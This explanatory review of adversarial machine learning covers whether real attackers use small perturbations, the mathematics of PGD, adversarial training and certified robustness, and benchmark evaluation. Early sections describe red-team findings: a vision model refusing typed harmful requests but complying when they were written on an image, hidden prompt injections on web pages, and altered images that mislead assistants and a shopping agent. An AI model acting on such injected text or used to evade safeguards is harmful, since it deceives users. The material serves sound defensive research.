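An attacker may also have to do more than fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The system doesn't respond immediately either, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what worked.

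The effort and money an attack takes probably explain much of this behavior. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count an attack's queries, but a criminal also has to consider the hours of work. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. The literature thus had little evidence of whether a small perturbation was ever the option that took the least effort and money.

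This evidence has a serious gap because it can miss attacks that went unnoticed. The security company's sample included only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so a page that it misclassified with high confidence would never have reached the experts. An incident database likewise includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this limit at the end of their talk, when they returned to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

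Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a similar view as members of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. It found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that compute gradients, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which attackers don't have for most commercial systems. In one test, a model that answered questions about images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the request was written visibly on the picture. Because the team was only imitating attackers, its findings are better evidence of what would work than of what criminals do.

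Concealment is common in one newer kind of attack, which plants written instructions for AI systems on web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found about 15,400 such instructions, 87% of them invisible to visitors. Page code and styling were enough to hide them, without small changes to an image. Many of the instructions were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away, and a separate scan by Google found mostly pranks and experiments, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

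### Images that an assistant interprets for a user

Attackers benefit from hiding their changes when someone asks an AI assistant about a picture, because that person sees the picture but may not check the answer against it. A bank teller can read a check without help, but someone who asks whether a photograph is authentic, or which of two watches is better, usually wants the assistant's judgment because they don't trust their own.

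*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that alter an image so that an AI assistant perceives something else while the user still sees roughly the original. The assistant then gives an honest answer about the wrong image, and the user believes it. The researchers accept that attackers on earlier systems could often use stickers or other visible means, but they argue that the harm here arises because the user has no sign that the assistant is responding to a different image.

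They tested commercial models from early 2026 without access to their inner workings, using techniques about ten years old.

| Question to the model | ℓ∞ budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this photograph of a historical event real? (8 photographs) | 8/255 | Six models called the event fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials |
| Who is this public figure? (90 altered photographs) | 8/255 | Four models missed the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and gave the attacker's chosen name in 22% to 54% |
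| Which of these two smartwatches is better? | 4/255 | Most models stopped recommending the one whose picture had been altered |
| Is this medicine safe in pregnancy? | 32/255 | All but one of the models called a dangerous drug safe |

The budget of 32/255 was necessary because the models could read the text on the package. Prominent text makes an image harder to disguise from a model, and the larger changes needed to overcome it are easier for people to see.

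These attackers fit the stealth argument better than anyone in Gilmer and colleagues' survey, though not completely. Someone who wants to cast doubt on a famous photograph has to start from that photograph, but a dishonest seller can keep taking new pictures of the product until one works. Like the boxing pirate, a person who wants to get a forbidden picture past an assistant's filter needs no stealth, because the audience is meant to recognize what it shows.

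An attacker may not need to hide the change completely, even when a user will see the image. Zhang and colleagues report that their perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave noticeable traces in high-resolution images. They argue that the attack can still succeed if it fools only some of the people who see it, since a false story may spread before anyone corrects it. This again makes stealth a matter of degree. Their success rates measure the models' answers, not how many users would have noticed something wrong.

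The model's answer can also reveal the attack. In one test, the attacker had altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes so that the model would take them for Nike Air Jordans. The model recommended the shoes, as intended, but mentioned Air Jordans by name. A norm limits the change to the picture, not the model's answer, so a change too small to see can still produce an answer that alerts the user.

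Zhang and colleagues also gave a shopping agent a page of search results with one product's picture replaced by an altered photograph of a candy watch. The agent recommended that product as more premium than its competitors. As agents do more of the shopping, fewer people may look at the pictures before a purchase. The seller then mainly has to worry about an auditor who inspects the image later, and the image only needs to look like a routine product photo to pass.

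The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not that they are the easiest option. A seller could also retouch a photograph openly or lie in the product description. Zhang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 about what platforms should do if these attacks start to appear outside experiments, so they were warning about a plausible threat, not documenting a real attacker.

Artists and photographers who alter their pictures to stop image generators from imitating them keep the changes small to avoid spoiling the work, not to deceive viewers, and they may even announce the protection. They want to publish a particular picture, so the starting input is fixed. How much visible change they will tolerate depends on the picture and its audience. Volunteers in the 2025 study of altered face photographs could often pick out the altered version, but they had the original next to it, which the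 audience for a published picture normally doesn't. Robust error also measures success poorly here, because it describes a finished model's answer to a single input, and the artist wants to disrupt a generator that someone else may later train on several of the pictures.

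## The argument that norm balls make attack, training and proof workable

Attacks, adversarial training and robustness proofs all involve the highest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. An attacker looks for a change that comes close to causing this maximum loss. Adversarial training has to find such a change for every training input repeatedly, because each update to the model's parameters changes the maximum. A proof needs an upper bound on the maximum. Supporters of norm balls argue that research should use them because they make all three tasks manageable, while sets of changes that better match human judgment don't.

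Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, started from the problem most people would like to solve, finding a change that alters the model's label but not the oracle's. They called this too general to be useful in practice. Nobody has a formula for the oracle, and a network's score can rise and fall in complicated ways. They therefore replaced the condition on the oracle with a limit on the ℓp norm of the change, and the network with a linear approximation. The simplified problem has an exact one-line solution.

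### The best attack on a linear model

Suppose a change δ to the input moves a model's score by w·δ, where w is a list of weights. If the attacker may use any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε, the largest possible movement is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. A standard inequality, Hölder's, guarantees that w·δ never exceeds ‖w‖q times ‖δ‖p, which gives the upper limit. The following perturbation reaches it:

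$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{\,q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

Take a model with two inputs, weights of 3 and −4, and a budget of 0.1. The best attack depends on the norm:

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm | Size of w in the dual norm | Best perturbation | Movement of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
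| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker changes every value by the maximum allowed. Under an ℓ2 bound, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its weight, and under an ℓ1 bound, the attacker puts the entire change into the most influential value.

A neural network isn't linear, but near any given input its gradient provides a linear approximation. Putting the gradient of the loss in place of w and using the ℓ∞ row of the table gives the fast gradient sign method:

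$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The attack needs only one gradient, which training software can already compute quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

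For a deep network, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the far side of the ball. PGD deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each value. For an ℓ2 ball, the attacker multiplies any perturbation δ longer than ε by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. Both operations take almost no time compared with computing a gradient. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. A value that starts at its original brightness and moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after four steps,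 and clipping keeps it there for the other three.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. Formulas of this kind go back to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. Earlier methods fit the same formula. Training on fast gradient sign examples, for instance, solves the inner problem with a single linear step.

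A developer can update the parameters by finding a bad δ and then taking a normal training step on x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut, because the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, since networks have kinks where the gradient jumps and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

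A network's loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem of finding the maximum could not be solved. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and running it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The ball seems to contain many peaks of almost equal height, so an attacker who has found one gains little by looking for another.

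From this they conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where security is required only against attackers with realistic computing power. They also acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak might exist somewhere in the ball. A hundred thousand starting points are very few for a ball with 2^3,072 corners. Every run also followed the gradient, so the experiment is little evidence of what another kind of search might find.

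Their own results show that more searching still paid off.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Short PGD (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Longer PGD (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| 100 steps with 20 random restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

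A small increase in loss is enough to flip the label of a borderline image, which is probably why restarts lowered accuracy even though the peaks had similar heights. Accuracies of 89% and 46% were impressive in 2017. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model had reached 73.71% at the same budget, against a stronger set of attacks.

Cheap approximations to the inner maximum can fail badly. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on fast gradient sign examples with large perturbations learned to recognize that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. Training against a seven-step PGD attack requires seven extra gradients for each update, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. It also requires a larger network, and some small networks trained this way ended up giving every image the same label.

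PGD reports the highest loss it has found, which can't exceed the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees. If the attack misses a peak, training doesn't specifically lower it, and an evaluation with the same attack won't reveal it. Failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists, and researchers have repeatedly broken defenses that had survived their designers' own attacks.

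### Proof for a linear classifier

A linear classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x + b is easy to prove robust. An attacker has to move the score by |w·x + b| to reach the boundary, and an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move it by at most ε‖w‖₁. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

$$r(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

and no further. With weights of 3 and −4 and a score of 0.7, the radius is exactly 0.1. For an ℓ2 budget the divisor is ‖w‖₂, which gives 0.14.

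Large inputs make these radii tiny. For a 224×224 color image, a linear classifier whose weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 has a weight vector with an ℓ1 norm of about 1,505. Confidence of 95% corresponds to a score of about 2.94, so the radius is 0.002, half of one step on the 256-level brightness scale. Brau and colleagues use linear classifiers to distinguish certifiability from robustness, which people easily confuse. A model may be certifiable, meaning that a guarantee can be computed for it, and still be fragile because the guarantee covers a very small radius. A network might also resist every attack even if no one can prove that it does.

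The linear case also removes the need for a search during training. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss of logistic regression has a closed form. For a label y of 1 or −1, it is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

The dual norm term, ε‖w‖₁, is subtracted from the model's margin, and the loss becomes negligible once the margin comfortably exceeds this term. Attack, training and proof all use the same term. Norm balls are most convenient here, but all of this depends on the model being linear.

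### Why the same ball is hard for a network

Most networks in this research contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into 0 (off). Once the on-off pattern of the units is fixed, the rest of the network is linear. An ℓ∞ ball adds only linear constraints, since it requires each input value to lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. A standard linear solver can then determine whether any point in the ball with that pattern changes the label. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

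In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver that avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear problems. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only if repair fails. Katz and colleagues used it to check the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyze, but still small compared with image-recognition networks.

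They also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Verification can be this hard because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, so it computes "or", and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "and". Such units can be combined into a network whose score crosses a threshold only when a long logical formula is true. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around an image whose pixels are all 0.5 contains every combination of 0s and 1s, and extra units can rule out the values in between. Deciding whether the score crosses the threshold anywhere in that ball then means deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

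The ball in this construction is just a box with equal sides. All the difficulty comes from the network, so choosing a simpler set of perturbations can't remove it.

In practice, exact methods struggle even with modest image classifiers. Mangal and colleagues cited a 2021 competition in which leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network, and completed the analysis for at most about 80% of the images.

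### Settling for an upper bound

A verifier can avoid the exact problem by proving something slightly stronger than necessary. Interval bound propagation does this by tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe this as pushing a box through the network, layer by layer. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst corner of the final box, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

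The box can be much too big. Suppose a network has one input, x = 0.5, a budget of 0.1 and two hidden units:

1. The input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The first unit, ReLU(x), lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The second unit, ReLU(2x − 0.5), lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The score is twice the first unit minus the second, minus 0.2. Taking the lowest value of the first and the highest of the second gives 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.1.

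A positive score means the right answer, so the method fails to certify this input. But the true score is 0.3 everywhere in the ball. Both units rise and fall with x, so one can't be at its lowest while the other is at its highest. The intervals don't capture this because they give each unit's range separately.

Convex relaxations keep more of it. If a unit's input z might lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with the triangle

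$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

where h is the unit's output. These are linear constraints, so a linear solver can find the lowest possible score over all of them. In the small example both units stay on throughout, and the method returns exactly 0.3. In a deep network, the triangles allow combinations that the real network can't produce, and the errors build up. Leading verifiers reduce them by splitting units into cases, which brings back some of the exponential cost.

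Melis and colleagues show how much verification depends on training a network with the proof in mind. They first took networks trained on PGD examples and gave a modern verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images. They then trained new networks of the same design to match the PGD-trained network's predictions even under attack, while also keeping the interval bound on the loss low.

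| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Certified training, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified training, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The entries of "about 0%" are rough because they rest on only ten images per network. True robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69% for the network with certified training at 8/255, while the available evidence suggests it could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99% for its PGD-trained counterpart. But the certified network is nearly 20 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

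Oddly, training with tighter relaxations tends to produce worse networks than training with crude intervals. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize. Training with intervals also changes the network until the intervals fit it fairly well.

### Guarantees from smoothness and from noise

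Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so a network made of layers with a constant of 1 also has a constant of at most 1. If the highest score beats the runner-up by a margin M, the prediction is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

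$$r(x)=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the radius is about 0.141, or 36/255, which is also the most common test radius in this line of work. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

Every ordinary network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a huge number, and so a certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers that preserve length, for example with matrices that only rotate or reflect their input. Attention, the operation at the core of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of its input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

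Randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability of the most likely class, and p′ that of the runner-up. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the vote can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p')\big)$$

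as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If every other answer counts toward the runner-up, then p′ = 1 − p and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

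The hardest case for the theorem is a base classifier with one flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the image that far straight toward the boundary would put half of the copies on each side. Any other classifier that gives 90% "cat" answers needs at least as large a shift to lose the vote. The formula gives a positive radius whenever p is above 0.5, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the same condition. The guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

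The certificate covers the voting procedure, which takes a lot of computation to run. Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate it from samples, usually with at least 99.9% confidence. If σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the evaluator can conclude only that p is at least about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises the largest possible radius to about 1.9. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test these methods on just 1% of the ImageNet validation images to save time.

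The base classifier also has to recognize noisy pictures. Later versions clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned images differ more from real ones as σ grows, which lowers the classifier's accuracy. They therefore searched for the noise that confuses the classifier most and trained on it. This search is close to PGD, even though the method's appeal was that it needed no knowledge of the network.

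### What researchers can certify in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reported ℓ2 results for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the largest of which had two billion parameters. The table shows these results alongside two ℓ∞ figures from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

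| Images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | SortNet, listed by Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
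| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues got their CIFAR-10 results using extra training images from an image generator. Without those images, their best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%. On ImageNet, larger networks kept doing better, whereas in earlier work the gains had leveled off quickly.

The 81.7% is further from solving the problem than it looks, because the budget is so small. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step has an ℓ2 length of 0.22, which already exceeds the budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Shifting every value by the familiar 8/255 has a length about 12 times the budget. On a 224×224 image, a one-step shift has a length of 1.52, so a radius of 1 doesn't permit it either. These budgets allow larger changes to a few values, but they are well below the point where most people would start to doubt that the label is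 still correct.

A network certified in one norm may also have little robustness in another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 cut its accuracy to 21.0%. A network trained with interval bounds had 35.3% certified accuracy at the same ℓ∞ budget, but it classified only 48.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.6% for the first network.

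Researchers working on certificates seem to have chosen the norm to suit their proof technique. Intervals fit ℓ∞, while Gaussian noise and length-preserving layers fit ℓ2. Much of this research uses ℓ2, even though Goodfellow's measurements on MNIST digits had already given evidence against using ℓ2 distance to judge whether two images share a label.

### Other sets that are just as workable

Almost none of this mathematics requires a norm ball. The min-max problem makes sense for any set of allowed changes, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it with a general set before choosing the ℓ∞ ball. Danskin's theorem requires the set to be closed and bounded, and the linear attack requires only that w·δ be easy to maximize over it.

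For example, each value i could have its own budget εᵢ. The best linear attack would then move the score by

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|w_i|$$

If each pixel had its own perturbation budget, PGD would clip each pixel to its own range, and interval bound propagation would start from a box with unequal sides. Neither would need more computation than it does now. This threat model could allow large changes to the background of a handwritten digit and small changes near the ink, which a single ε cannot do. The obstacle is that someone would have to choose the budgets for each image, which brings back the labeling work that the norm ball was meant to avoid.

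Rotations and shifts are an even clearer case. They can cause large pixel changes, yet three numbers describe any rotation combined with a shift. An evaluator could test every angle from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of two, with every whole-pixel shift of up to three pixels in each direction. This requires testing 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 images, fewer than the 2,000 gradients in Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack on an MNIST image. Unlike PGD, a grid search can't get stuck at a local maximum, though it might miss an error that occurs only at an angle between two grid points. Turning the search into a proof also requires a bound on how much the score can change between neighboring points.

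A grid becomes impractical when there are many parameters. Ten parameters with ten settings each give ten billion images. Mangal and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers write a rotation as a matrix and confine its parameters to an ℓp ball. They treat this as support for ℓp research because methods built for pixels carry over to the new parameters. That is a reasonable point about methods but a weaker defense of the usual threat model, since the norm now limits an angle and the pixels can change by any amount.

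The Wasserstein distance is a different kind of alternative. It measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. Moving a white dot one pixel sideways is a small change by this measure, whereas in ℓ∞ it is the largest change possible. The set of images within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original is convex, so an attacker can run PGD with a projection onto it. The projection takes an iterative calculation instead of a clip, which makes attacks slower. The basic version also holds total brightness constant, so it can't describe a photograph getting lighter. Muthukumar and colleagues' projected displacement measure is another workable option.

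Tractability rules out some threat models. Nobody can run PGD against human judgment, and learned distances such as DreamSim give sets that are awkward to project onto and hard to use in a proof. But many other threat models are tractable, so tractability can't explain why researchers chose the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 over them.

Norm balls have a useful symmetry that image-specific sets lack. If x′ lies within ε of x, then x lies within ε of x′. Mangal and colleagues describe a deployed model that checks each incoming image, which someone may have altered, and refuses to answer unless it can certify the prediction. A certificate around the altered image also covers the original, so the model must give both the same answer. A budget based on the original image, such as one that allows larger changes to the background than to the ink, gives no such assurance, because the defender would have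 to work it out from the altered copy. With present methods, the model would often refuse to answer. At ε = 8/255, the certified network that Melis and colleagues trained could give a correct, certified answer for only 35.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### Studying what is easy to compute

Critics can fairly object that researchers chose a problem because they could do mathematics on it, then came to treat it as the security problem itself. As Mangal and colleagues, who defend norms, put the complaint, the threat model is too weak because real attackers don't restrict themselves to small changes, and too strong because it assumes an attacker who can set every pixel independently, which requires complete control over the model's input. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign, for example, can make an obvious change but can't set each pixel, because the final image also depends on the camera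 and the weather.

The usual reply is that a guarantee has to cover every allowed change, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet, so someone must first specify exactly which changes are allowed. Carlini and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2019. They wrote that a precise definition makes robustness computable in principle, though the exact calculation is usually intractable and evaluators have to approximate it. Mangal and colleagues add that certification could end the cycle in which a stronger attack defeats each new defense.

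They also argue that accuracy and provable robustness do not fundamentally conflict if images from different classes are at least 2ε apart. With two classes, cats and dogs, one could score an image by taking its distance to the nearest possible dog, subtracting its distance to the nearest possible cat, and halving the result. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it is at least ε on every cat and at most −ε on every dog. It therefore classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of ε. However, computing it requires knowing every possible cat and dog, and the gap between 53.69% and 73.55% on ordinary photographs shows that training is still far from finding a similar function.

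A proof does need a precisely defined set. But a range of angles is precisely defined, and so is a box with a different budget for each pixel. The need for precision is a reason to reject vague definitions such as "similar" images, but not a reason to prefer norms over other exact definitions. A precisely defined set can also be a poor choice, as Tramèr and colleagues' tests of a certified MNIST model showed.

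The case for norm balls is strongest when the aim is to develop methods. Within about six years, researchers used them to devise a one-line attack, a training procedure that still underlies most defenses, and several kinds of proof. Ease of computation is a weaker reason to use them when the aim is to find out whether a particular system is safe. If a camera might hang slightly crooked, testing the system on 1,519 rotated and shifted pictures would be more informative than a certificate for changes too small to brighten the image by one brightness level.

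## The argument that a fixed budget makes defenses comparable

Once researchers fix the dataset, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, each classifier has a single robust accuracy. If they can measure it, they can catch false claims and rank defenses from different papers. The argument depends on whether they can measure it, and on whether higher robust accuracy means a better defense.

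### What counts as breaking a defense

If a classifier's designers say only that it resists small perturbations, they can dismiss any counterexample as too large. But if they report 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a critic can test the claim by publishing altered copies of 4,500 of the 10,000 test images. Anyone can compare these with the originals to check that no value has moved by more than 8/255, then run the classifier on them. If it gets all 4,500 wrong, its robust accuracy is at most 55% and the claim is false.

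Carlini and colleagues wrote that a defining property of scientific research is that its claims are falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could contradict them. They also wrote that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the threat model the defense's designers declared. If the designers claim that a model resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 don't refute that claim, because on a CIFAR-10 image such a change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.5. Carlini and colleagues still considered such examples useful research, since they may show that the system has little practical value.

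The rule stops critics from changing the terms afterward, but it also lets designers pick terms that suit them. Carlini and colleagues limited this freedom by allowing a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues let designers choose the norm and the budget, noting that the right choice depends on the task.

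### Scores that later attacks lowered

By mid-2018, critics had shown that 18 published defenses were less robust than their designers had reported, according to Gilmer and colleagues. A weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is, and readers can't detect this from the published figure alone.

Sometimes other results in the same paper show that a defense's reported robust accuracy is too high. Gilmer and colleagues used the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker. Suppose a defense reports 70% accuracy against white-box attackers and 50% against attackers who can only query the model. A white-box attacker could ignore the extra knowledge and run the query attack, so robust accuracy against white-box attackers can't exceed 50%. The white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that exist, perhaps because it got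 stuck at a local maximum of the loss. The same reasoning applies when a model does better against attackers who will accept any wrong answer than against attackers who need a particular one. These checks catch some bad evaluations, but an evaluation can pass them all and still be wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues saw no simple solution, because computing the metric exactly is NP-hard in general. As long as researchers estimate it with available attacks, a stronger attack can overturn any reported value. Gilmer and colleagues found it disquieting that the field relied so heavily on a single metric when later work so often falsified its reported values.

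This is a strong objection to the rankings of the time, but it partly supports the case for exact claims. Critics could measure how far each defense fell short because its designers had published a figure for a particular kind and size of change. Some of the trouble also came from rules that a norm and a budget don't set, such as whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Several defenses tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Detection is easy if the attacker has to choose a method first, because any fixed method produces images with a statistical pattern that a detector can learn, but it is much harder if the attacker sees the detector first. Many papers didn't specify the order, and Carlini and Wagner broke many of the detectors by designing attacks against them. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of proposed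 and broken defenses.

### A standard attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reviewed several earlier attempts to give all defenses the same test. Contests at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they could identify only the best defenses at the time. The website RobustML collected claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but outsiders seldom submitted any. The benchmark DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attack and defense but averaged the results over the attacks, which makes a model look more robust than it is. If one attack fools a model on 40% of the images and another fools it on a different 20%, the model's accuracy averages 70% over the two attacks. But an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60% of the images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 40%.

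In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) argued that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate a defense incorrectly, because attacks needed new settings for every defense. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 defense, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing that network's class scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing its answers, and PGD then found many more errors.

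Their alternative loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 9, 6 and 3, and the correct class scores 9, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The loss becomes positive when the model gives a wrong answer.

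Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- A version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same method with the new loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- An attack called FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
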